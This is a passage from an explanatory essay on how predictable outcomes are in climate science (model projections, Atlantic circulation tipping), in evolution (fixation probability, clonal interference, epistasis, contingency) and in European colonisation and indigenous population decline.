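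The size of the response is much less certain than its direction, mainly because clouds change too and their effect is hard to calculate. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Some newer models project considerably more warming than earlier assessments suggested. Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues (2020), in *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models*, found that models with faster warming in recent decades also tend to project more future warming, so comparing models with the observed trend can help identify projections that are too high.

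### How past projections turned out

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the global temperatures that followed. Ten agreed with observations. Of the rest, four projected too much warming and three too little, according to Skeptical Science.

Some of these errors came from wrong assumptions about emissions, not from the physics. James Hansen's 1988 projection ran too warm largely because it assumed more methane and chlorofluorocarbons than accumulated. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, had restricted chlorofluorocarbons. To separate the two sources of error without rerunning the old models, Hausfather's team divided the warming in each projection by its change in forcing and did the same for the real world. On this comparison, 14 of the 17 projections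 agreed with observations.

Adjusting the projections after the event is fair here because they specified their assumptions in advance and scientists can estimate the actual forcing separately. Without these conditions, such adjustments could excuse any failure. The early successes are impressive because global temperatures had been flat or falling slightly since the 1940s, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have got the right answer by extending the recent trend. But the 17 projections share much of the same physics, so they are not 17 independent successes, and the test covered only average surface temperature. RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, welcomed the results but noted that uncertainty remained about how strongly the climate responds to forcing.

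### Physics supplies the response, people supply the emissions

Zeke Hausfather argues that models should be judged on their physics because "future emissions depend on human behaviour, not physical systems". A climate projection is therefore a conditional forecast of how much the planet will warm if people emit a given amount.

The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. People currently emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. The table applies these figures to three possible emissions paths over the next fifty years to show how much the forecast depends on emissions. It ignores other greenhouse gases.

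| Annual emissions over 50 years | Total (billion tonnes) | Extra warming, best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall steadily to zero | 1,000 | 0.45 °C | 0.27–0.63 °C |
| Stay the same | 2,000 | 0.90 °C | 0.54–1.26 °C |
| Double steadily | 3,000 | 1.35 °C | 0.81–1.89 °C |

The best estimate is three times as high for the last path as for the first. Better physics would narrow the range in each row, but choosing which row to use requires a forecast of technology, politics and economic growth, none of which can be derived from the energy balance.

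### How much regional climate is left to chance

Even with known emissions and a perfect model, the climate of a particular region would remain uncertain for decades. Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*. They ran one climate model 30 times for the years 1920 to 2100, with the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences each time. They changed only the starting air temperatures, by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree. Within weeks, the day-to-day weather in the runs had diverged completely.

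All 30 simulated worlds warmed on average, but from 1963 to 2012 some had strong winter warming across most of North America, while in others, parts of the continent cooled. Averaging the runs removed most of these differences and left a general warming. People live through only one such history, so fifty years of cooling winters in one region would not refute a correct projection of global warming, and rapid warming there over the same period might be due largely to chance. Estimates of how much chance contributes to a regional trend depend on how realistically this one model represents natural variation. Chance matters less over larger areas and longer periods, because regional swings partly cancel while the warming from greenhouse gases accumulates.

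### A possible threshold in the Atlantic

The energy-balance equation assumes that the climate responds smoothly, but the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation might not. This system of currents carries warm, salty water north near the surface, where it cools, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. The flow helps to sustain itself because the salt it brings north makes the water there denser. Rain and melting ice dilute that water, which can weaken the flow. A weaker flow brings less salt north, so the water becomes even less dense.

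The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that such a feedback can produce two stable states. In a simplified version of his model, q is the strength of the flow as a fraction of its strength without added fresh water, and F is the supply of fresh water in suitable units. Dilution weakens the flow by 1 − q, and the current carries the fresh water away at a rate of q times that dilution, so a steady flow requires

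F = q(1 − q)

As F rises from 0 to 0.24, the flow weakens gradually to 60 per cent of its original strength. At 0.25 it falls to half. Above 0.25 the equation has no solution, and the northern sinking stops. Reducing F to 0.2 would not restart it, because the collapsed state is also stable at that level. If F grew by 0.001 a year, a 10 per cent error in estimating the threshold would shift the predicted collapse by 25 years. Many more factors affect the real ocean, and continuous measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004.

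Scientists broadly expect the Atlantic overturning circulation to weaken this century, but they disagree about whether and when it might collapse. The IPCC concluded in 2021, with medium confidence, that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, inferred a loss of stability from sea-surface temperatures since 1870 and estimated with 95 per cent confidence that the circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* that such estimates depend too heavily on the choice of data and assumptions. Using the same approach, they got dates from 2050 to beyond the year 8000.

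Climate models have not resolved the disagreement. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (2025), Baker and colleagues found that the circulation weakened but survived in 34 models under extreme warming or large additions of fresh water, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections* (2025), Drijfhout and colleagues examined models run past 2100 and found that the deep northern sinking shut down in every model run with high emissions and in some run with intermediate or low emissions. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a collapse, since a weak, shallow circulation can persist after the deep sinking has stopped.

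## Beneficial mutations and repeated evolution

Forecasts of evolution usually rely on an advantage, unlike climate projections, which rely on an outside force. If the carriers of a new gene variant keep leaving slightly more offspring than their rivals, the variant tends to spread until every member of the population carries it, which biologists call fixation. However, most beneficial mutations disappear soon after they arise because their first few carriers happen not to pass them on, so a forecast that a single new mutation will reach fixation is usually wrong.

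### Why most beneficial mutations disappear

The selection coefficient, s, measures a variant's proportional advantage in reproduction. In a population of constant size, each copy of an ordinary gene leaves one copy in the next generation on average, and each copy of a variant with s = 0.01 leaves 1.01. That extra 1 per cent makes almost no difference at first. If the number of copies left varies at random around its average, a new mutation with this advantage has about a 36 per cent chance of leaving none in the first generation. Within ten generations it has an 83 per cent chance of disappearing, compared with 84 per cent for a mutation with no advantage. Biologists call these random changes in frequency genetic drift, which is strongest when a variant has few copies.

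In 1927, J. B. S. Haldane calculated a beneficial mutation's chance of long-term survival. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* (Cui and Yuan, 2018) explains that he assumed s is small and that both s and the population size are constant. He also assumed that the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent chance events occur when their average rate is steady. While the mutation is rare, the descendants of one copy hardly affect those of another, so their fates are nearly independent.

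Let p be the chance that one copy's line of descent never dies out. The copy leaves 1 + s copies on average, and each of those also has a chance p of founding a lasting line, so the average number of lasting lines is (1 + s)p. In a Poisson distribution with that average, the chance of getting none is e^(−(1 + s)p). This must equal the chance that the original line dies out, so

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

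For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −p − p²/2. That gives p + p²/2 ≈ (1 + s)p, and subtracting p from both sides leaves p²/2 ≈ sp, or

p ≈ 2s

A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has only about a 2 per cent chance of fixation, and otherwise it disappears.

Haldane's calculation sets no upper limit on the number of copies. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, allowed for the size of the population and for variants that start at any frequency. In a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, a variant that starts at frequency x reaches fixation with probability

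u = (1 − e^(−4Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here s is the advantage from carrying one copy, and two copies give twice that advantage. If a few individuals do most of the breeding, a smaller "effective" population size replaces N in the exponents. A new mutation starts at x = 1/(2N), so the top of the fraction is 1 − e^(−2s), or about 2s. In a large population the bottom is almost exactly 1, which gives Haldane's answer. In a small population the bottom is noticeably below 1, so the mutation's chance is higher. *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013) points out that a mutation in a finite population needs to reach only 2N copies to be permanently safe from loss.

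Drift can outweigh an advantage in a small population. Among ten individuals, a new mutation with s = 0.01 has a 6 per cent chance of fixation, and one with no advantage has a 5 per cent chance. Among a million, the chances are 2 per cent and one in two million. The same advantage therefore multiplies a mutation's chance of fixation by 1.2 in the small population and by about 40,000 in the large one.

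The factor of 2 in Haldane's result depends on his assumptions about reproduction. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the more general form 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. If that variance were 10 instead of 1, as it might be in a species where most individuals leave no young and a few leave many, the chance of fixation for a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage would fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Cui and Yuan also cite a result for mutations that shorten the time between generations instead of adding offspring. Their chance of fixation is s/ln 2, or about 1.4 per cent for the same advantage. Under all these assumptions, a new mutation with a small advantage is far more likely to disappear than to spread.

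### Repeated mutations and the first 300 copies

A population may get the same mutation many times. If each occurrence independently has a 98 per cent chance of disappearing, the chance that all n disappear is 0.98ⁿ. This falls just below 5 per cent at n = 149, so with 149 occurrences the chance that at least one succeeds is just over 95 per cent.

How long that takes depends on how often the mutation arises. Suppose it arises once in every hundred million gene copies per generation. A population of a million, with two million copies, gets it once every 50 generations on average and needs about 7,450 generations for 149 occurrences. A population a hundred times larger needs about 75 generations. A forecaster therefore can't say even roughly when a useful mutation will spread without knowing how often it arises.

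The same calculation applies to copies that exist at the same time. While the mutation is still rare, the probability that all k copies die out is about e^(−2sk). The table gives this probability for s = 0.01.

| Copies of the mutation | Chance that all their lines die out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 37% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 300 | 0.2% |
| 500 | 0.005% |

In a population of a million, a beneficial mutation is nearly safe from drift once it reaches 300 copies, which is only 0.015 per cent of all copies of the gene. A single beneficial mutation usually dies out. If such mutations keep arising, one is likely to succeed, but success becomes nearly certain only after one line has established itself.

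From then on, growth is close to deterministic. The ratio of the mutation's copies to its rivals' grows by a factor of about e^s per generation. It has to rise from about 1 in 2N to about 2N to 1, which takes

(2/s) ln(2N) generations

For s = 0.01 and a million individuals, that is about 2,900 generations. The mutation spends about the first 1,000 generations below a frequency of 1 per cent, then takes about 900 to rise from 1 to 99 per cent. Mutations that survive have usually spread faster than average at first by chance, so the average sweep is somewhat shorter than the formula predicts. Stephan and Laurent (2026), in *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes*, use an equivalent formula for organisms with one copy of each gene.

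At 25 years per human generation, 2,900 generations would be more than 70,000 years. For the forecast to hold, the mutation has to stay beneficial for that long, which requires a stable environment, and no better rival can appear. The occurrences also have to be independent. If the climate makes the mutation harmful, all 149 occurrences fail together, just as averaging a million tosses of a bent coin doesn't remove its bias.

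Changes in the environment matter most while the mutation is rare. Cui and Yuan replace the advantage s with a weighted average of its values over time, with each generation counting slightly less than the one before. With an average advantage of 1 per cent, the first hundred generations carry about 63 per cent of the weight. A mutation that would help in most conditions can easily disappear if it arises during a long run of bad conditions.

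### When a better rival appears

In a large population, several beneficial mutations often spread at once. If the organisms reproduce asexually, two mutations that arise in different individuals can't combine, so their lineages compete (clonal interference) and at most one can take over.

In *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks*, Kvitek and Sherlock (2013) grew three populations of yeast, each with about a billion cells, for 448 generations on a constant, limited supply of glucose. They sequenced the DNA of each whole population about every 70 generations, which revealed any mutation carried by at least 1 per cent of the cells. They found 117 mutations. By the end, 74 were less common than at their peak, and 42 of those had disappeared. Mutations spread to every cell in only one population, where four in a single lineage took over together.

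A mutation carried by 1 per cent of a billion cells has ten million copies, so drift can't explain these losses. We can't tell from sequencing alone whether a mutation helps, so some of these mutations may have had no benefit and spread only because the cells carrying them were successful for other reasons. But 32 of the 42 that disappeared were in genes that had mutated more than once in the experiments, which suggests that most of them were beneficial. The lack of fixations is weaker evidence than the disappearances, because the experiment was short. Even a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage would need about 400 generations to spread through a population of a billion cells.

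The lineages that dominated at the end each carried at least three mutations that were probably beneficial. To succeed, a new mutation had to arise in a cell that already had several others, and Kvitek and Sherlock describe the result as "survival of the luckiest". A mutation's own advantage therefore did not predict well whether it would succeed.

The changes were easier to predict at a broader level. One gene, *MTH1*, mutated independently 19 times across all three populations. More than half of the mutations in repeatedly mutated genes affected three signalling networks, which yeast uses to detect and respond to changes in its surroundings. Most of the mutations probably damaged the proteins involved. Cells that stop responding to such changes can keep growing in a vessel where conditions stay constant. Kvitek and Sherlock then starved 18 of the evolved strains, and all died faster than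 the original yeast. Their advantage depended on the steady supply of glucose.

Sex reduces interference because recombination can bring two beneficial mutations together on one chromosome. Stephan and Laurent argue that interference can still slow evolution considerably. Suppose one mutation gives a 1 per cent advantage and another gives 2 per cent, and the second has become common by the time a chromosome with both appears. That chromosome has a 3 per cent advantage over the original type, but only 1 per cent over its main competitor, so it spreads about as slowly as the weaker mutation would alone. If recombination is rare, the chromosome with both also takes longer to appear, which adds to the total time. Their model leaves out drift and assumes that the two advantages add up, which is often untrue.

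### The same gains from different mutations

Interference makes it hard to predict which mutation will take over, but the population's fitness, meaning how fast its members multiply in competition with others, may still be predictable. In *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014) tested this by first letting 432 lines of yeast evolve separately from one ancestor for 250 generations. They then chose a single cell from each of 64 lines, covering a range of fitness, used each cell to found ten new populations, and let all 640 populations evolve for another 500 generations.

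Average fitness rose by 6.6 per cent, and the populations became more alike because those with less fit founders gained more. The researchers divided the variation in gains among its sources.

| Source of variation in fitness gains | After 250 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's fitness | 31% | 46% |
| Other effects of the founder's genes | 3% | 4% |
| Chance during evolution | 49% | 29% |
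| Measurement error | 17% | 21% |

Two founders with the same fitness but different mutations had nearly the same expected fitness gain. The founder's fitness predicted this gain well when it was averaged over ten populations. Predictions for a single population were much less reliable, because chance still accounted for more than a quarter of the variation after 500 generations.

The mutations behind the gains were not predictable in this way. When the team sequenced about a hundred evolved strains, they found 1,150 new mutations, and all but four were unique. Populations shared mutated genes more often than exact mutations. In 24 genes, at least three populations had mutations that probably affected how the gene worked, while chance alone would produce about four such genes. But populations from the same founder were no more likely to share mutated genes than populations from different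 founders.

This last result helped to explain why fitter yeast gained less. The best-fitting explanation was that each beneficial mutation helps less in a fitter organism, whichever mutations made that organism fit. If fitter founders had instead had fewer improvements left to make, their descendants should have collected fewer beneficial mutations, but they collected just as many. Populations with the same founder should also have had more mutated genes in common than they did if each mutation had helped only in combination with particular others.

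Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on others. In global epistasis, it depends on them only through their combined effect on fitness. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues tested for this directly by disabling three genes, one at a time, in 18 strains of different fitness. Disabling each gene helped the less fit strains most and made almost no difference in strains about 8 per cent fitter than the original ancestor.

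### Why fitter organisms gain less

The 2014 experiment did not explain how unrelated genes could be linked in this way. In *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, Reddy and Desai (2021) showed that the pattern appears almost automatically when fitness depends on many interactions between genes.

Suppose there are 100 interactions, each of which adds or subtracts one unit of fitness, and a new mutation reverses ten of them at random. In an organism with 50 helpful interactions and 50 harmful ones, the mutation reverses five of each on average, and fitness stays the same. In a fitter organism with 80 helpful and 20 harmful interactions, it reverses eight helpful ones and two harmful ones. That costs 16 units and gains 4, for an average loss of 12. In general, if a mutation reverses a fraction v of the interactions, its average effect is

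−2v × (current fitness − average fitness of all possible genotypes)

Individual mutations vary around this average, and some still help, but a mutation is less likely to improve a fitter organism. As with the pressure of a gas, the regularity comes from adding up many nearly independent effects, and it can break down when a few strong effects dominate. In *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* (2023), Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues note that in some bacteria and proteins, beneficial mutations help more in fitter genetic backgrounds. They also warn that measurement error can exaggerate the usual pattern. For example, if researchers underestimate a strain's initial fitness, they will overestimate how much a mutation improves it.

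The pattern has nevertheless held up in much larger tests on yeast. Persson, Stenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness*, followed more than 18,000 populations derived from strains that each lacked one gene, and found that fitness predicted adaptation almost perfectly. Ardell, Martsul and colleagues (2024), in *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis*, measured the effects of about 100 mutations in 42 strains and six environments. The relationship between a strain's fitness and the effects of new mutations had nearly the same slope in every environment, but the level of fitness at which most mutations switched from helpful to harmful varied.

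Fitness in one environment may be a poor guide to fitness in another. *Replaying the Tape of Life* (Lobkovsky and Koonin, 2012) describes an experiment on the gut bacterium *E. coli* in which mutants that grew equally well on glucose differed greatly on other foods. Mutants with changes in the same gene tended to behave alike, so a forecaster would have needed to know which gene had changed as well as how fit the bacteria were. In a more recent yeast study, however, the growth of evolved strains in other environments was fairly predictable, because the mutations had affected only a few underlying traits (discussed in *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, Udekwu and Marx, 2026). It is less clear whether those traits would also predict growth in environments very unlike the tested ones.

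### Twelve populations of bacteria

The longest test of repeated evolution began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor and gave them all the same glucose medium. According to Reddy and Desai, the populations' fitness followed very similar curves over 50,000 generations, rising quickly at first and then more slowly, although different mutations became fixed in different populations.

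Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito (2018) conclude in *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* that laboratory populations may be far from their maximum fitness even when adaptation has slowed sharply. They compared five mathematical models with data from Lenski's bacteria and from several yeast experiments, including a new one of their own. Four of the models had a maximum fitness. The fifth, a power law, had none, and it correctly predicted how adaptation proceeded in a variety of species and conditions. In this model, growth rate is proportional to some underlying trait raised to a power k. If k were one half and each mutation added one unit to the trait, the first 100 mutations would raise the growth rate by 10 units and the next 100 by only about 4, but the gains would never stop. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues similarly doubted that the level at which their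 yeast seemed to converge was a true maximum.

Lenski's medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it, after more than 30,000 generations, and so gained a second food supply. Someone who had watched the twelve fitness curves for the first 30,000 generations would have had no reason to expect this.

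According to Lobkovsky and Koonin, growth on citrate required several earlier mutations that gave no advantage by themselves. Selection therefore could not favor them. Such a mutation becomes fixed only by drift or by sharing a genome with a successful one, so the calculation showing that repeated beneficial mutations are likely to succeed doesn't apply to the intermediate steps. This is an example of contingency, in which an outcome depends on particular earlier events that could have gone differently.

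How rare the change was also depended on the conditions. Scott Minnich and colleagues at the University of Idaho later selected directly for growth on citrate, and within about a hundred generations they had *E. coli* that could do it. The figure of one success in twelve comes from bacteria that had glucose every day, so it would be a poor estimate of how often *E. coli* evolves to use citrate when it has little else to eat.

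### Contingency and convergence

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that replaying the tape of life from an early point would produce a very different result. In Lobkovsky and Koonin's summary of his view, evolutionary paths that start almost identically diverge exponentially, much as the paths of two pinballs do. On this view, humans are an accident that would almost certainly not happen again.

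Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion based on convergence, in which evolution arrives at similar outcomes from different starting points. He argued that only a limited number of designs work well in the physical world, and that evolution reaches many of them repeatedly. He therefore expected a replay to produce many familiar features, probably including something like human intelligence.

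The eye is a common example of repeated evolution. People and octopuses both have eyes in which a lens focuses an image on a layer of light-sensitive cells, but their last common ancestor, which lived more than 500 million years ago, had at most a much simpler organ. An eye can evolve gradually from a patch of light-sensitive cells to a cup, then a deeper pit and finally an eye with a lens. Each step improves vision straight away, unlike the intermediate steps towards growth on citrate. Optics also limits the number of ways to form a sharp image.

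Human and octopus eyes still differ in detail: in people, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave the eye through a blind spot, while in octopuses they run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. Insect eyes have a different design, with many small lenses. Predicting that animals living in light will evolve eyes would therefore be safer than predicting that those eyes will have a single lens, and nobody could have predicted the blind spot from optics. The starting points were not fully independent either, because very different animals use related genes to control the development of their eyes.

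Lists of convergent features are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they leave out features that evolved only once, such as human language or the elephant's trunk. To estimate how likely a feature was to evolve, a forecaster would need to know how many lineages had a comparable opportunity and never evolved it. Lenski's experiment provides that count for growth on citrate, but nobody has a similar count for intelligence.

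Gould is right about most details at the level of DNA, about which particular species appear, and about innovations that need several useless steps first. Conway Morris has the better case at the level of function, when the same selection pressure lasts a long time and many small improvements lead towards a workable design. Passagem-Santos and colleagues describe a similar division in the laboratory, where replicate populations rarely share DNA changes but gain fitness at much the same rate. The informative part of a fitness forecast is the size and timing of the gains, since a population under selection in a constant environment could hardly be expected to lose fitness.

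DNA changes can be highly repeatable when few of them are beneficial, so repeatability does not depend only on the level of description. Lobkovsky and Koonin describe experiments in which *E. coli* evolved resistance to three antibiotics. Resistance to chloramphenicol and doxycycline involved about a dozen genes, and the exact mutations varied widely. Resistance to trimethoprim involved mutations in one gene and the stretch of DNA that controls it, and these appeared in much the same order in different populations. In nature, cows and langur monkeys, which both ferment plant material in the front part of the gut, independently acquired seven identical changes in the digestive enzyme lysozyme.

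Sometimes the path is easier to predict than the destination. de Visser, Elena and colleagues (2018) explain this in *The utility of fitness landscapes and big data for predicting evolution* using a landscape in which height represents fitness. If mutations interact only weakly, the landscape has one broad hill that a population can climb by many routes, so a forecaster knows where the population will end up but not how it will get there. If mutations interact strongly, there are many separate peaks, and an early accident can decide which one the population climbs. Once it has started up a peak, though, few routes may lead upwards, so the remaining steps become easier to predict.

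Experiments have only partly supported such forecasts. Researchers predicted that an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics would adapt to the drug cefotaxime through four particular changes in a strict order. A later experiment partly confirmed this, but the first mutation to become fixed strongly influenced the whole path. In a similar test, a plant virus departed entirely from the predicted route and explored other combinations of mutations. De Visser's team point out that researchers can measure only a tiny part of any real fitness landscape, and that the landscape can change as organisms adapt, partly because they alter their own environment. By 2018, the only evolutionary forecasts the team considered useful in practice were those that help to choose influenza vaccine strains, and these used simple models that left out interactions between mutations.

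## Settlers and indigenous peoples

European settlers in the Americas, Australia and New Zealand had better weapons than the indigenous peoples, more resistance to several deadly diseases, and much larger populations to draw on. These look like the large, lasting advantages that make an outcome predictable, as when a beneficial mutation has enough copies that it will almost certainly spread through the whole population. Some writers conclude that the displacement of indigenous peoples was predictable as soon as the first settlers arrived.

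The word "displacement" can cover three outcomes: Europeans taking political control, the indigenous population collapsing, and settlers becoming the majority and taking most of the land. These did not always happen together. Spain conquered central Mexico within a few years and the indigenous population collapsed, yet it made up about 60 per cent of the colony's people when Spanish rule ended three centuries later. In New Zealand, settlers became the majority while Māori still governed much of the North Island. In India, the British took control without either of the other two outcomes.

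### Germs, livestock and migrants

In *Ecological Imperialism* (1986), the historian Alfred Crosby asked why people of European descent predominate in several regions far from Europe. These regions, which he called Neo-Europes, include Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Uruguay and most of the United States and Canada, and nearly all are temperate. Crosby argued that the settlers succeeded there largely because of the plants, animals and diseases they brought. Their wheat and cattle thrived in the familiar climate, their weeds spread over ground the livestock had trampled, and their diseases killed indigenous people who had no immunity. In the wet tropics, European crops and animals did badly, and local diseases killed the Europeans.

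Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) tries to explain where those advantages came from. Thirteen of the 14 large mammal species domesticated before modern times came from Eurasia. Farming there supported dense populations living close to animals, where infections such as smallpox and measles took hold and survivors acquired immunity. Dense populations also supported states and metalworking. This explains why germs travelled mainly from Eurasia to the Americas and Australia. The same explanation gives no reason to expect Europeans to replace the people of India, who had the same animals and diseases. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson object in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* that Diamond ignores institutions and whatever made societies diverge in more recent centuries.

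James Belich's *Replenishing the Earth* (2009) puts more weight on migration. He argues that many indigenous peoples coped with European colonisation for generations by trading, fighting and adapting, but that a faster kind of settlement, beginning around 1815, overwhelmed them. Steam transport, credit and enthusiasm for emigration filled whole regions with settlers within a decade or two. The number of English speakers rose from about 12 million in the late eighteenth century to about 200 million in 1930.

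Migration alone would have made Māori a small minority in New Zealand, though disease and war reduced their share further. About 2,000 Europeans lived there in 1840, when Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. By 1881 there were about 490,000, a doubling roughly every five years. Over the same period, the Māori population fell from perhaps 80,000 to about 46,000, and its share of the total fell from 98 to 9 per cent. If the Māori population had stayed at 80,000, its share would still have fallen to 14 per cent.

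### How large the losses were

Nobody counted the population of the Americas in 1492, so Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published regional estimates and arrived at 60.5 million people. The middle half of their results ran from 44.8 to 78.2 million. Europe had 70 to 88 million people at the time, according to The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019). Koch and colleagues estimate that the indigenous population fell by 90 per cent over the following century, to about 6 million.

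The regional estimates disagree far more than the total suggests.

| Region | Lowest and highest estimates (millions) | Where many or recent estimates fall (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | under 3 to over 52 | about 20 |
| Inca territory | 4.1 to 43.8 | about 20 |
| Central America | 0.8 to 13.5 | 4.75 to 6 |
| Amazonia | 1 to 20 | 8 to 20 |
| United States and Canada | 0.9 to 18 | 2.8 to 5.7 |

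For the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, scholars working from the same eyewitness report have reached figures between 60,000 and 8 million.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers estimate the population before contact. Colonial officials usually counted people only after the first epidemics, so a historian has to divide the number of survivors by the share who survived. If a census found a million people, the original population was 10 million assuming 90 per cent had died, but 20 million assuming 95 per cent had, so a small change in the assumed loss doubles the estimate. Early twentieth-century scholars who treated the colonial counts as pre-contact populations got very low totals.

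Koch and colleagues attribute the collapse to epidemics. War, enslavement, forced labour and hunger also killed people and made the epidemics deadlier, and the records are seldom detailed enough to separate these causes. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the scale of the loss is well established. Even the low end of the middle range implies that the Americas had nearly 40 million fewer indigenous people a century later.

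Australia's population before colonization is also uncertain, though the numbers are smaller. In 1930, the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown suggested that at least 250,000 people, and possibly more than 300,000, lived there before the British arrived in 1788. In the 1980s, other scholars argued for 750,000 or more, partly because smallpox had spread through the south-east before settlers reached most of it. By the early twentieth century, fewer than 100,000 remained. The population therefore fell by about two-thirds to nine-tenths. In New Zealand, the usual estimate is about 100,000 Māori when James Cook arrived in 1769, and the 1896 census counted about 42,000.

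### Where Europeans ruled without replacing anyone, or lost

British forces conquered most of India between 1757 and 1849, largely with Indian soldiers. In 1901 fewer than 200,000 Europeans lived there among nearly 300 million people. Disease put the newcomers at a disadvantage. Acemoglu and colleagues report that in Bengal and Madras, between 70 and 170 of every 1,000 British soldiers died each year in the early nineteenth century. Among local soldiers in the same army, the rate was 11 to 13 per 1,000, lower than for British soldiers at home.

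West Africa was even deadlier for Europeans. In the first year of one settlement in Sierra Leone, 46 per cent of the Europeans died, and 72 per cent of the Sierra Leone Company's settlers died in 1792–93. On Mungo Park's 1805 expedition, 87 per cent of the Europeans died on the way from the Gambia to the Niger, and the rest died before the expedition ended. Most such deaths were from malaria and yellow fever, to which adults who had grown up with them had usually acquired some immunity. Until the mid-nineteenth century, Europeans mostly stayed on the coast, where they bought enslaved people, gold and other goods. They conquered most of the interior only after 1880, with quinine and rapid-firing guns, and had given up nearly all of it within a century. Even in South Africa, where the climate suited them and they took most of the land, Europeans never made up much more than a fifth of the population.

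Europeans therefore had the advantage in disease resistance only in some places, depending on which diseases were present and who had grown up with them.

The Norse reached North America around the year 1000, and tree rings show that they were cutting wood in Newfoundland in 1021. They had iron weapons, which the local people did not, but this advantage was little help to a few dozen families without reinforcements. The nearest Norse colony, in Greenland, probably never had more than a few thousand inhabitants and could not supply a steady flow of migrants. According to the sagas, written about two centuries later, the settlers left because of fighting with the local people.

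Elsewhere, indigenous peoples adopted what had made the newcomers strong. The Comanche acquired horses that had spread from Spanish settlements, and from the mid-eighteenth century they dominated the southern Great Plains for about a hundred years. They traded with some Spanish settlements, raided others, and in the 1830s and 1840s sent war parties hundreds of miles into Mexico. Smallpox, cholera, drought and the loss of the bison herds weakened them. In 1874 the US Army captured and shot more than a thousand horses belonging to the Comanche and their allies at Palo Duro Canyon, and the last independent Comanche bands surrendered the following year.

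The Mapuche of southern Chile held out even longer. They killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and another governor in 1598, then destroyed or forced the Spanish to abandon every town south of the Biobío River except island and coastal outposts. In 1641 Spain negotiated a treaty that treated the river as a frontier. The Mapuche had no single ruler to capture, and they became skilled cavalry. Chile used railways, telegraphs and modern rifles to take their territory, but only between 1861 and 1883, more than three centuries after the first Spanish invasion. Someone who predicted in 1550 that the Mapuche would eventually lose their independence would have been right, but the prediction would have been no use to the twelve generations on either side who lived before it came true.

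### Settler deaths as a test

In a 2001 study, Acemoglu and colleagues compared many former colonies, mainly to explain why some are richer than others. They argued that where Europeans could expect to survive, they settled and set up institutions that protected property, while in deadlier places they set up governments designed to extract wealth. To test this, they estimated the yearly death rate Europeans would have faced in each colony, mostly from nineteenth-century records of soldiers' deaths.

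For the step in the argument about settlement, the table divides the colonies into four groups by estimated death rate and gives the average share of people of European descent in each group in 1900.

| Estimated annual deaths per 1,000 Europeans | Average European-descended share in 1900 |
|---|---|
| Below 65.4 | 32% |
| 65.4 to 78.1 | 26% |
| 78.1 to 280 | 8% |
| 280 or more | 0.5% |

People at the time knew about these risks. When a British committee was looking for somewhere to send convicts, one of the leading proposals was an island up the Gambia River. The committee rejected it because it considered the likely death toll too high even for convicts, and the government chose Australia.

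Death rates were still a fairly weak guide to any particular colony. Across 73 countries, the European share was about 8 percentage points lower for each doubling of the death rate, but death rates accounted for only 31 per cent of the variation. High wages attracted many Europeans to the Caribbean despite the risk. The Spanish Crown restricted migration to its American colonies, partly to keep control of the colonists. India had far fewer Europeans than the average for colonies with similar death rates, perhaps because hundreds of millions of people already lived there. Acemoglu and colleagues note that many tropical regions were richer and more densely settled in 1500 than the temperate regions that Europeans later settled. Low settler mortality therefore often coincided with a sparser indigenous population, and the table cannot show how much each contributed to European settlement.

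The economist David Albouy pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries in the study's main sample had death rates borrowed from other countries, often on evidence he considered mistaken. The study also combined deaths among soldiers in barracks, soldiers on campaign and labourers, and used bishops' deaths to fill a gap in the Latin American records. When Albouy tried to correct for these problems, the link between settler deaths and modern institutions was no longer reliable.

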